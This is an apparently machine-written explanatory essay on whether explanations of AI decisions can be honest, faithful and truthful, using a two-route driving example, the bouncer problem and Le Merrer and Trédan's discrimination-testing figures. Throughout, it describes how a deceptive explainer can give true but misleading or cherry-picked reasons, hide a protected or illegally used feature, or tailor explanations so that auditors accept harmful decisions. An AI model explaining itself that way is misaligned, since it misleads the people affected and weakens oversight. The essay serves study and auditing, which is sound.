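# Whether explanations of AI decisions can be honest and truthful

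## What would make an explanation of an AI decision honest or true?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an automated system did one thing and not another, such as refusing a loan, recommending a drug, or sending a car down a particular road. Research on producing such accounts is called explainable AI. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) traces the demand for them to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. One of these, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections by applying if-then rules, and a critic soon questioned whether such rules were useful for teaching. Most current systems learn from data and contain no such rules, so a person or another program has to construct the explanation, which can be mistaken, incomplete or deliberately false.

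An explanation of an AI decision involves up to three parties. The decision-maker is the system that decides, the explainer is the system or person that gives the reason, and the recipient is the person or body that receives it. A language model that justifies its own answer is both decision-maker and explainer. A bank that turns down an applicant on the advice of a credit model is only the explainer. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to show what can go wrong. If the model used illegally obtained data, the bank could give a different reason that fits everything the applicant can see, and the applicant would never learn that there were grounds to sue.

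### Two routes

Many of the systems at issue are learned agents, which learn how to choose actions through training rather than having a programmer write the rules. Reinforcement learning is one way to train them. At each step, the agent is in some state (its situation, as far as the system represents it), takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. The expected return is the total reward the agent would collect on average from a given state onward by following that policy, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

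In the example used throughout, an agent driving a car must choose between two routes to the same place. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and, when traffic jams, 90 minutes with probability 0.1. The reward is minus one for every minute on the road. The expected return is therefore −30 on A and −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90) = −27 on B. The agent takes B, and the passenger asks why.

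### True, faithful, plausible, complete, honest

Suppose the answer is "B is faster on average", and B is in fact faster. That may still not be why the car chose it. Perhaps the operator trained the car to pass a client's shops, which are on route B, and travel time played no part. A faithful explanation correctly represents what produced the decision, so in that case the answer would be true but not faithful.

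*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the system's output will change when someone alters the thing the explanation names. The second, validity, requires the alteration to be of a kind that training prepared the system for. Otherwise the system's response is extrapolation and shows little about how it normally decides.

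The same test works on the car. If the chance of a jam is p, route B takes 20 + 70p minutes on average, which passes 30 when p is one in seven, about 14%. So if "faster on average" is the real reason, the car should switch to A when the chance of a jam is higher than that. If it still takes B at 20%, when B averages 34 minutes, something else explains the choice, provided the car's training included traffic like this. Such tests are much harder to apply to language models, which a later section covers.

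An explanation is plausible if its recipient finds it convincing. Most passengers, who cannot see route A from where they sit, would accept "The police have closed route A" even though it is false. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method constructs after the decision, are especially prone to being convincing but false. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that some piece of information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

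An explanation can be more or less complete. Madsen and colleagues split the score their model gives a possible output into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. They require the concepts to cover at least a stated share and the remainder to be shown. An explanation that attributed 70% of a loan refusal to income and listed the other 30% as unattributed would be incomplete, but it would disclose the gap. An omission is harder to notice when a variable inside the model is labeled "sports" but also encodes gender. The numbers attached to that variable can be exactly right while the label omits what an applicant would most want to know.

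Honesty, unlike the other four, depends on the explainer's intent and evidence. An honest explanation is given without intent to mislead, and it states what the explainer has grounds to believe and how sure the explainer is. If an employee of the car's operator reads an out-of-date manual and tells the passenger that the car always picks the shorter road, the explanation is honest but false. If the car wrongly estimated the chance of a jam at 2% and reports that figure, its explanation is honest and faithful, and the mistake is in the decision it describes.

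The opposite case is the troublesome one. Both statements in "B usually takes 20 minutes, and A takes 30" are true, but they leave the passenger unaware that one trip in ten on B takes an hour and a half.

### What the recipient already knows

Which true statement explains a decision depends partly on what the person asking already knows. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who already knows that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing needs to learn how asbestos fibres are connected with cancer. His job is the explanation for someone who knows about that connection but not about him.

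Their definition starts from the situations the recipient considers possible, all of which include the fact to be explained. A statement explains that fact if it names a cause of it in each of those situations where the statement is true, if no smaller part of the statement would do as well, and if the recipient does not already know the statement to be true. Under this definition, the passenger who knows the roads but not what the operator trained the car to do needs to be told that it minimises average travel time, while the passenger who knows the aim but not the roads needs the figures 0.9 and 0.1.

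Every why-question also implies a comparison, a "rather than". *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026), which covers explanations for programs such as a hospital's nurse scheduler, takes this point from research in psychology. Answering "Why B rather than A?" requires the two sets of travel times, while answering "Why B now rather than B in an hour?" requires information about how traffic changes during the day.

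Besold and Uckelman argue that telling a rejected applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" gives a reason only in the way that a parent's "because I said so" does. To count as an explanation, they say, a reason must bear on the purpose of the question and leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way. The reason can be approximately true rather than strictly true. Their example is the successive models of the atom in twentieth-century physics, which explained a great deal although later ones replaced them.

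An explanation has to do more than satisfy its recipient, or the closed road would be as good an answer as any. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) shows how far an explanation depends on its recipient. In its example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. The answer works because Bob can infer that it was sunny there, and it would work less well if he knew that it had rained all week. But to say "because" is also to claim a causal dependence, and Bob's knowledge cannot create one. A man's taking birth control pills might make it less surprising to a sufficiently ignorant observer that he is not pregnant, but it does not explain why he isn't.

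So the recipient's knowledge determines which of the real causes to mention, but not what those causes are. This also limits how far an explanation can approximate. A simplified model of the atom still lets a student predict things, but a simplified account of a loan refusal that omits the deciding factor leaves the applicant worse equipped to act, and so fails by Besold and Uckelman's own standard.

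*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) points out that Halpern and Pearl do not discuss discrepancies between explainer and recipient, or whether the explainer's own beliefs are adequate. Their formal definition therefore does not cover an explainer that knows too little or has a goal other than the recipient's understanding.

### Lying, misleading and not caring

The standard account of how a true statement can mislead comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice argued that conversation is a cooperative activity in which each speaker expects the others to contribute what its purpose requires. He sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner).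 Because listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, they draw conclusions that go beyond the words. For example, a teacher who writes a reference letter for a philosophy job and mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance implies that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

In that letter the teacher breaks the maxim of Quantity openly and expects the reader to notice. A speaker can also break a maxim quietly, and Grice observed that he is then liable to mislead. "B usually takes 20 minutes" misleads in this way even though it is true. The passenger assumes that the answer includes whatever matters to the choice, and wrongly infers that there is no rare disaster to mention. Grice also allowed for a speaker who opts out by announcing that he will say no more. An operator that openly refuses to disclose its routing method explains very little, but it doesn't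 mislead anyone.

Lying means asserting what you believe to be false, and it may not be very different morally from misleading someone. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) retell an example from the linguistics literature in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past fortnight, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. They call this clearly dishonest and conclude that honesty in speech requires cooperation in Grice's full sense, which includes more than avoiding falsehood. They add a maxim of their own, Consideration: do not assert something if you have reason to think that the listener, given what is at stake for them and the evidence you have, would not want to rely on it. "About 20 minutes" may be a fair answer for a passenger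 on the way to the shops, but not for one with a flight to catch, unless the explainer adds how often the estimate turns out wrong.

An explanation can also go wrong when the speaker neither holds a false belief nor wants to cause one. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that honest speakers and liars both pay attention to the facts, the former to report them and the latter to hide them. A liar must at least think he knows the truth. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true, though they may be. He chooses them to suit his purpose and hides only his indifference to the truth.

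Several writers have since applied the term to text from language models. *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses one example, a paper by Sparrow and Flenady from the same year. The idea also applies to explanations. If a company trains a customer-service model solely on how satisfied customers are with the reasons it gives for refusals, some of those reasons will be right, but not because the training rewarded accuracy.

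### Can a machine be honest?

All of this assumes a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and it is not obvious that a routing program or a language model has either. One answer is that honesty is then the wrong word. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues tie honesty to trust, which they distinguish from reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, and when it fails they are annoyed but have no cause to feel betrayed. To trust something is to treat it as a person, so on this view honesty applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. They take no position on whether any AI system qualifies. A tool can be accurate or inaccurate, but any dishonesty belongs to the people who built or deployed it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar view from the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who defines the bullshit of language models by their designers' intent because he holds that AI lacks beliefs in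 any meaningful sense.

The other answer is that researchers can sometimes find something in the machine that functions as a belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that in some cases they can determine from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true. A model is then dishonest if it states what it "believes" to be false, and incompetent if it states a falsehood that it assesses to be true. The document concedes that honesty is "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot determine what the model assesses to be true. *Machine Bullshit* simply treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. Developers have also begun to write honesty into their specifications. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces passages from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. They rule out creating false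 impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature, and ask the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These passages set out the developer's standard and are not evidence that Claude meets it.

In 2021, Evans and others identified a weakness in the second answer. If honesty means only that a system states what it believes, a system that would gain from saying something false has an incentive to believe it. They preferred to hold AI to a standard of truthfulness, which requires its statements to be accurate. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that the problem is that this definition of honesty is too narrow. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, so that he can pass a lie detector and infiltrate a flat-earth society. Everything he says at the meeting is sincere, but the scheme as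 a whole is a deception.

A bank could do much the same without any pill by denying the program that writes its refusal letters access to the illegal data that the credit model uses. The program would then have no information that cast doubt on its letters, and inspecting it alone would reveal nothing wrong. This is a strong reason to examine the makers and operators too, even if machines can be honest in some sense. It is also a reason to assess faithfulness separately, because whether an explanation represents what produced the decision is a factual question that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

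### The 2022 proposal

Krajna and colleagues, at the University of Zagreb and the Ruđer Bošković Institute, ask what an explanation would have to contain if the explainer might be an adversary. Most of their paper surveys methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents. The proposal comes near the end as a statement of position, illustrated with variants of the shortest-path problem, which is closely related to the two routes. They observe that explanations can help cooperating parties agree, help opponents deceive each other, or do some of both, and they wanted standards that would make it harder for a malicious explainer to fool an auditor. They list three requirements for a truthful explanation.

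An explanation of an AI decision should be proactive. It should describe the present situation, as a reactive explanation does, but also the expected consequences of the action and its alternatives. It gives these consequences as a consequence profile, which lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

An explanation of an AI decision should take account of the risk attitudes of the parties involved, meaning how much weight each gives to bad outcomes relative to the average outcome.

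And it should state the decision-maker's epistemic constraints, the limits on what it knew, could compute or searched when it decided.

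## Can the person who receives an explanation tell whether it is true?

A person who is refused a loan usually gets one decision and one explanation. They can check the explanation against what they know about themselves, such as whether their income is below the lender's stated minimum, but they can't check whether income affected the decision. This matters more when whoever explains the decision has a reason to mislead them.

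### Cooperative and adversarial settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds software to help doctors detect skin cancer wants the doctors to understand it, and an engineer debugging her own model has nobody to deceive. But a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to contest the refusal, so it benefits most from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

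The same technique can help in one setting and do harm in the other. If a tool gives the engineer five different explanations of one prediction, she can read them all, and any of them may point her to a fault. But if a bank has five explanations, it chooses which one to send, and the customer sees only that one.

People learn to trust human experts partly by hearing their explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that this works because the exchange continues over time and the listener can test the explanations. A doctor whose explanations keep turning out wrong loses patients. Someone who applies for a mortgage once can't punish the bank this way and has little to test its explanation against.

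### Many explanations fit one decision

Most post-hoc explanations of a decision about a person are either feature attributions or counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution scores each piece of information about the person, called a feature, by how much it contributed to the decision. Two popular methods are LIME, which is based on how the model behaves for cases close to the person's, and SHAP, which compares the person with a reference population. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher.

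Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about one person and got markedly different results. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest. The researchers also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of bank customers' records.

A bank can influence its explanations even earlier, when it chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. SHAP scores also depend on the reference population. In a small constructed example, switching from one group to the whole population moved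 almost all of the score from one feature to another.

The resulting explanations can all be true. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. This is true, but the bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

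Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, and that an examiner therefore can't pick out the correct explanation. This seems right about some questions but too strong about others. There may be no fact about whether income contributed 40% or 50% of a refusal, because the methods for calculating this measure different things. But there is a fact about whether the model would have given the woman the loan if she were a man, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

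*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) also suggests that some explanations are better than others. It tests three models that make similar predictions and all decide by one protected feature. Two of them cause SHAP or LIME to name an irrelevant feature instead. AXE, a measure for evaluating explanations, scored the correct explanation above the others every time. The right answer was clear because each model's decisions depended on one feature, but real credit models are rarely that simple.

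Some explanations include a prediction that the recipient can test. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) considers an insurer that wants its customers to become safer drivers but doesn't want to publish its pricing model. Suppose it gives them a simplified model, which predicts that a $200 tracking device will cut the premium by $300. If the real model cuts it by only $100, a customer who buys the device loses $100. Vo and colleagues prove that the simplified model can rule out such losses, whatever a change costs the customer, only if it never overstates the saving from any change that really lowers the premium.

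They recommend naming a specific change and the premium that would result. The customer can then compare the saving with the cost, and can't lose money by following the advice if the stated premium is correct. The customer can check the premium by making the change and applying again, but has to pay for the device first. Getting the stated premium shows only that the change was enough to alter the result. The woman in the earlier example could meet all three of the bank's conditions, get her loan, and still not know about the fourth.

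### The unfairness theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, tried to formalize the recipient's disadvantage as a theorem, which they call the unfairness of explainability. (Brcic also co-authored the 2022 proposal.) In the theorem, the recipient is a verifier who reads the explanation and then accepts or vetoes the decision.

They start from the claim that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the entire computation that produced it from the available inputs. This record is called the execution trace. But a verifier needs an explanation precisely because they can't follow that computation, so the explainer has to simplify, and several simpler accounts will fit the same decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy then suppose that the decision-maker profits when the verifier accepts a harmful decision. They call the profit malignant gain and write it f(D,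 C), where D is the decision and C is the verifier's verdict. The theorem has two parts:

(a) Short of the execution trace or something equivalent to it, the verifier cannot tell apart the explanations that are consistent with the decision.

(b) The decision-maker's malignant gain increases as it gets better models of f, of the explainer and of the verifier.

The proof of (a) relies on the fact that many different processes could have produced any given set of outputs. Simplifying removes the details that would distinguish them. Some explanations that still fit the outputs may make a harmful decision look benevolent, and the verifier has no grounds for rejecting them without further assumptions. If a car takes route B, for example, "it minimises average travel time" and "it passes a client's shops" both fit what the passenger has seen.

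For (b), Brcic and Yampolskiy use the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A decision-maker with no information about the explainer, the verifier or its own rewards would therefore have no systematic way of getting harmful decisions accepted. But builders give real systems information about the task, and often about the people they serve, which also helps the systems choose decisions that will be accepted. A system that explains itself can choose its decision and explanation together. If the explainer is separate, the decision-maker controls only the decision and has to predict how it will be explained. This protects the verifier somewhat, but less as the decision-maker's predictions improve.

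This argument is informal. Brcic and Yampolskiy call it a proof sketch and leave open how strict "consistent" should be. The argument also doesn't fully support part (b). A decision-maker can ignore information it has no use for, so knowing more shouldn't reduce what it can gain, but it won't necessarily increase the gain. A better model of the verifier doesn't help the decision-maker if no harmful decision has an innocent-looking explanation, or if the verifier vetoes everything they can't check.

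Part (a) is convincing for someone who has one decision and no other evidence. The qualification "without some further assumptions" matters because recipients often have other evidence. A passenger who rides often can watch whether the car switches to A when jams become more likely. The execution trace would not be enough by itself, because the verifier would also have to know that it recorded the computation that actually ran.

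### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) treats both cases, with and without other evidence, more exactly. It compares an online service to a bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour and tells them it is because of their shoes.

Their model divides the features into permitted ones and protected ones. The protected ones are those the service doesn't want to admit using, either because the law forbids their use or for business reasons. A rule C is permissible if changing someone's protected features never changes the decision, that is, if C(l, d) = C(l, d′) for all permitted features l and all protected features d and d′.

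Someone turned away by a bouncer for wearing white shoes can see whether her shoes are white. She can also check that the explanation is compatible with the decision, since she would notice if the bouncer gave a reason for letting her in while keeping her out. But she can't check whether he turns away everyone else in white shoes. If she could, an explanation that mentioned only permitted features would be good evidence that the refusal didn't depend on a protected one.

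Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never expose a forbidden reason. Suppose the club may consider only whether a guest has white shoes and whether the guest has a ticket. That makes four kinds of guest, and since a rule can admit or refuse each kind, there are 2⁴ = 16 permissible rules. Each rule has an opposite, which admits exactly the guests that the first one refuses. In every such pair, one rule refuses the woman with white shoes and a ticket and the other admits her, so 8 of the 16 rules match the bouncer's decision. The pairing works for any number of features, so half of all permissible rules match any one decision. Whatever the bouncer's real reason was, some permissible rule would have had the same result, and an explanation based on that rule passes both of her checks.

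Many of these innocent rules are absurd, such as one that refuses this particular kind of guest and nobody else. Le Merrer and Trédan concede that "because it is specifically you" might not pass as an explanation, but they show that more credible false explanations are also easy to find for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of simple questions. So a recipient who rejects the absurd explanations still can't be sure that a credible one is true.

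Seeing more decisions narrows down the rules that could explain them, but it may not rule out every innocent one. If the woman also sees what happens to a guest with white shoes and no ticket, 4 of the 16 rules still fit. Seeing a third kind of guest leaves 2, and seeing the fourth leaves 1. At least one innocent rule will fit everything she has seen unless two guests who are alike in every permitted respect get different decisions.

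Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two people who have the same permitted features but get different decisions. In their example, a club tells a 62-year-old in a disguise that it doesn't admit people in disguise, then admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise and socks. A rule that ignores age could not produce both decisions. A permissible rule never produces an incoherent pair, because by definition it treats people with the same permitted features alike. If no possible pair of people is incoherent under a rule, its decisions depend only on permitted features, so it is permissible. Every rule that uses a protected feature to decide therefore has at least one possible incoherent pair.

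Anti-discrimination groups already test human bouncers in this way, by sending people who differ only in the characteristic at issue. Paired testing needs only the decisions, so it works whatever explanations the bouncer gives. But with software, the testers may not know which features to hold constant. Le Merrer and Trédan mention a study of Facebook's ad targeting that found up to 893 features in use. The test also misses proxies, which Le Merrer and Trédan set aside for simplicity. If a lender uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, two applicants who differ only in ethnicity have the same postcode and get the same answer, so the test finds no incoherent pair.

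### How many tests it takes

To find out how common incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on their version of the German Credit data, which describes 1,000 customers by 24 features and classes each as a good or bad risk. The networks correctly classified about 77% of the customers held back from training. Nobody designed them to discriminate, but four of the features they learned from count as protected here: employment, sex/status, age and being a foreigner.

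They took 50 customers who were not in the networks' training data and replaced each one's protected features with those of each of the other 49, leaving everything else unchanged. They then counted how often the decision changed across the 2,450 altered profiles.

| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Tests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex/status | 0.27% | about 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | about 327 |
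| Employment | 1.86% | about 245 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | about 201 |
| All four together | 4.25% | about 106 |

The last column is calculated as follows. If a share p of tests reveals an incoherent pair, the chance that n independent tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1% gives n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p), which is about 106 for p = 4.25%. The journal version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), and the preprint both give 160 for this case at a stated confidence level of 99%, but 160 is the number for 99.9%.

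These numbers are averages over 30 networks. For all four features together, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points, so some networks changed their decisions far less often than 4.25% of the time. At a rate of 1%, a tester would need about 460 tests rather than 106. A run of 106 tests without a changed decision is strong evidence against a rate of 4.25% or more, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

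Testers could also fill in the protected features at random. When Le Merrer and Trédan did this, changing one feature at a time, 8.09% of decisions changed. But random values produce unusual customer profiles, which a service might recognise as tests and treat differently. The service could also limit how many queries anyone may send.

Severe discrimination is much easier to find. Suppose that anyone the rule accepts from the disfavoured group would also get in as a member of the favoured group. A pair is then incoherent whenever the rule accepts the favoured twin and rejects the other. If P is the favoured group's acceptance rate and α is the disfavoured group's rate divided by P, this happens with probability P(1 − α). By US employment regulators' rule of thumb, an α below 0.8 suggests discrimination. If P is 60% and α is 0.8, 12% of pairs are incoherent and about 36 tests are enough. If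 α is 0.95, 3% of pairs are incoherent and about 151 tests are needed.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little practical chance of detecting the deception, and that this calls into question whether remote decisions can be explained at all. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, since nobody can apply for the same loan 106 times with a different age and nationality each time. The second depends on who does the testing, because a regulator with permission to query the model could easily run even 1,700 tests by computer.

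### Explanations tailored to each person

Software can write a different explanation for every recipient, which makes it easier to tell each of them what they want to hear. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) formally defines when this becomes deception. It treats a decision as a situation, a rule and an outcome. A statement about the decision is deceptive if it implies something false about any of the three. The deception is material if it changes whether the decision meets the hearer's own standard of acceptability.

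People can often see the situation and the outcome but not the rule, so a false statement about the rule is the hardest to catch. Abramowitz and Mattei illustrate this with voting. Suppose a committee elects the candidate who would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If there is no such candidate, it uses the Borda rule, which awards points according to how high each voter ranks each candidate. One year no candidate would beat all the others, and the committee tells a member who favours the Borda rule that it used that rule. The candidate with the most points did win, but the committee would have ignored the points if there had been a head-to-head winner. The explanation materially deceives a member who wants the Borda rule used every time, though not one who only cares that the candidate with the most points won.

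The car can produce the same problem. Suppose the chance of a jam on route B is 20% today, so route A is faster on average and the car takes it. The operator tells an impatient passenger that the car minimises average travel time, and tells a nervous one that it avoids any road that could take more than an hour. Both explanations fit the choice of A, but they can't both describe the car's rule, because if the chance of a jam were 10%, the first rule would lead to B and the second to A.

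Neither passenger could discover this alone from one trip. If they compare explanations, they learn that at least one is false, and a trip on a 10% day will rule one out. Abramowitz and Mattei say more generally that people may discover deception if they see the explanations that others received, receive a series of explanations that has to be consistent across decisions, or can audit the rule itself.

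Two explanations can differ without conflicting. A lender that tells one applicant about her income and another about his debts may be describing two real parts of the same rule, and it is good practice to tell each applicant the part they don't already know. A pair of explanations is suspect when no single rule could be consistent with both.

### What groups and auditors can learn

Recipients who pool their experiences can do some of what an individual can't. Le Merrer and Trédan point to researchers who learned how Uber's surge pricing worked by running 43 accounts at once. Without that kind of coordination, people who share whatever decisions they receive need on the order of N × ln N observations to see every one of N possible kinds of customer, or about 6,900 for 1,000 kinds. They also give up some privacy, since two loan applicants would have to show each other their savings and employment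 records to find out whether they form an incoherent pair.

An auditor who can query the system avoids both problems by querying it about invented customers. Bordt and colleagues write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless," and advise such an auditor to ignore them and test the decisions with data and tests the auditor chooses.

An auditor can use an explanation without trusting it. If the explanation states a general rule, the auditor can look for cases that break the rule. If a bouncer says that nobody gets in with white shoes, one guest inside wearing white shoes refutes him. If a bank says that it refuses everyone with an income below $3,000, a single approval below that figure refutes the bank, and an auditor might find one much sooner than an incoherent pair. This only works if the explanation implies something about how the bank treats other people. "Your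 income was relevant" doesn't, so almost no observation could refute it.

Some auditors may also see the source code and the training data. They can then check whether the bank set up its explanation tool sensibly, retrain the model with different settings, and produce their own explanations. Bordt and colleagues caution that the auditor still has no standard for saying the bank should have chosen a different, equally accurate model, even though the choice of model affects the explanations.

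How much an auditor gains by looking inside a model depends on what queries have already revealed. *Pando* (2026) proves a limit on how much reading a model's internals can improve predictions of its decisions, beyond what its answers and its own explanation provide. If the answers and explanation already describe the decision rule well enough, inspecting the internals adds nothing. Inspection therefore helps most when explanations are missing or false and queries haven't revealed the rule. It helps little if the company shows the auditor one model and uses another on its customers, a problem that cryptographic proofs can address and that a later section covers.

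## Must an explanation say what the agent expects to happen?

Krajna and colleagues illustrate the difference between reactive and proactive explanations with a self-driving car that stops suddenly. The reactive explanation is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it. The proactive one is that if the car hadn't stopped, it would have hit and possibly killed the pedestrian.

The reactive version satisfies most people because they know what happens when a car hits someone, so they can fill in the consequence themselves. Krajna and colleagues argue that reactive explanations always depend on the listener to do this, so they work only where the listener has the relevant experience. In chess or Go, a good move may bring an advantage so much later that nothing on the board seems to justify it at the time. A patient who hears that a program recommended a drug because of a blood test can't work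 out from this what the drug will do, or what would happen without it.

A proactive explanation also leaves a dishonest explainer less room to mislead people. Krajna and colleagues describe an algorithm that chooses an action for its long-term effects but explains the choice by citing benevolent nearer-term effects that would have led to the same action. An explainer that has to describe the long-term effects can still lie about them, but people can then compare its forecast with what happens.

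### Two explanations of route B

Suppose the passenger asks why the car is taking route B. A reactive explanation would be "Traffic on route B is light." This may be true, but it doesn't cover the rest of the trip or route A. A proactive explanation would be "Route B takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes otherwise, which averages 27. Route A always takes 30. The car picks the route with the lower average."

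The figures in that answer are the consequence profiles of the two routes:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 30 minutes (certain) | 20 minutes (90%) or 90 minutes (10%) |
| Average | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Chance of being the faster route | 10% | 90% |

The explanation also needs its last sentence, because a car that avoided long delays would have chosen A given the same figures. The next section covers how much the 90-minute trip should count.

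### Where the forecast comes from

A consequence profile requires a model that predicts what will happen, and Krajna and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A disentangled model represents the environment separately from the agent's policy. For the car, this would be a model of traffic that can estimate the travel time on any road, including roads the car would never take. An entangled model has the policy built in, so it predicts only what happens when this agent makes the decisions. A log of the car's past trips could provide one, for example by showing that the car arrives within 20 minutes of leaving this junction 90% of the time.

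Entangled models need much less computation, but they are more limited. A proactive explanation has to cover the alternatives too, and if the car never takes route A, its log contains nothing about that route.

Krajna and colleagues sketch what the explanation might look like in several versions of the shortest-path problem. If all travel times are fixed and known, it can list the best route and the runners-up, with a proof that no route is shorter. If travel times are random, a program can simulate the policy many times and show how often the policy uses each road and how the journey times vary. If an opponent can slow one road at each step, the simulation has to include the opponent's responses. Krajna and colleagues did not build or test such a system, but other researchers have built several of the parts.

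### What a value function leaves out

Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions with a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the car, Q is −30 for route A and −27 for route B. These numbers look like the agent's expectations, so it might seem possible to extract an explanation from them after training.

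In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that Q-values, the returns an agent expects from each action, are not in general enough to determine what it expects to happen. In their example, the agent first goes up or down. Either way, it then chooses between a final reward of 2 and a final reward of 1. There are no other rewards and later rewards are not discounted, so Q is 2 for both first actions. Someone who sees only these values can't tell which path the agent expects to follow.

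The proof concerns cases with more than one optimal policy, but adding up rewards loses information even when only one policy is optimal. The car's value of −27 for route B would be the same if B always took 27 minutes, or if it took 17 minutes with probability 0.9 and 117 with probability 0.1. A reader can't tell from the value whether the worst trip would take 27, 90 or 117 minutes.

Someone who has the finished policy and a good simulator can still run the policy and see where it goes. What the values don't preserve is which outcomes went into them during training. Yau and colleagues therefore record this as training proceeds. The method they adapt, Q-learning, updates its estimate after each step:

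Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Alongside Q, they keep a "belief map", H, which estimates how often the agent will later visit each combination of state and action:

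H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current combination, and a* is the action with the highest Q in the new state. For route B, the map would settle at around 0.9 visits to "B, clear" and 0.1 to "B, jammed". Multiplying these by the rewards of −20 and −90 and adding the results gives −27 again.

Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. The tables match at the start, and every update changes them in the same proportions. The map therefore shows what a value is based on, even when the value is wrong. In one test, a blackjack agent learned from a small, fixed set of past hands and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did this because it overestimated the chance that another card would take it over 21.

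The method has two main limitations. The developer has to decide to keep the map before training starts, and the map is large, because each combination of state and action needs an entry for every other one. A taxi task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 combinations, so its map has nine million entries. Neural networks can approximate the map, but the proof no longer holds, because their random starting weights make Q and H disagree at the start. Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from networks on small problems.

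### Spreading the value over time

A belief map shows where the agent expects to go but not when. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the value by time step instead. They define the expected future outcome Oₕ(s, a) as the average of some quantity h steps after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the quantity is reward, then

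Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

If each step is one minute and γ is 1, Route A has an expected reward of −1 in each of the first 30 minutes and zero afterwards, for a total of −30. Route B has an expected reward of −1 in each of the first 20 minutes, then −0.1 in each of the next 70, because there is a 10% chance that the car is still on the road. Its total is −20 − 7 = −27. This is the same total as before, but the minute-by-minute rewards also show the possible long delay.

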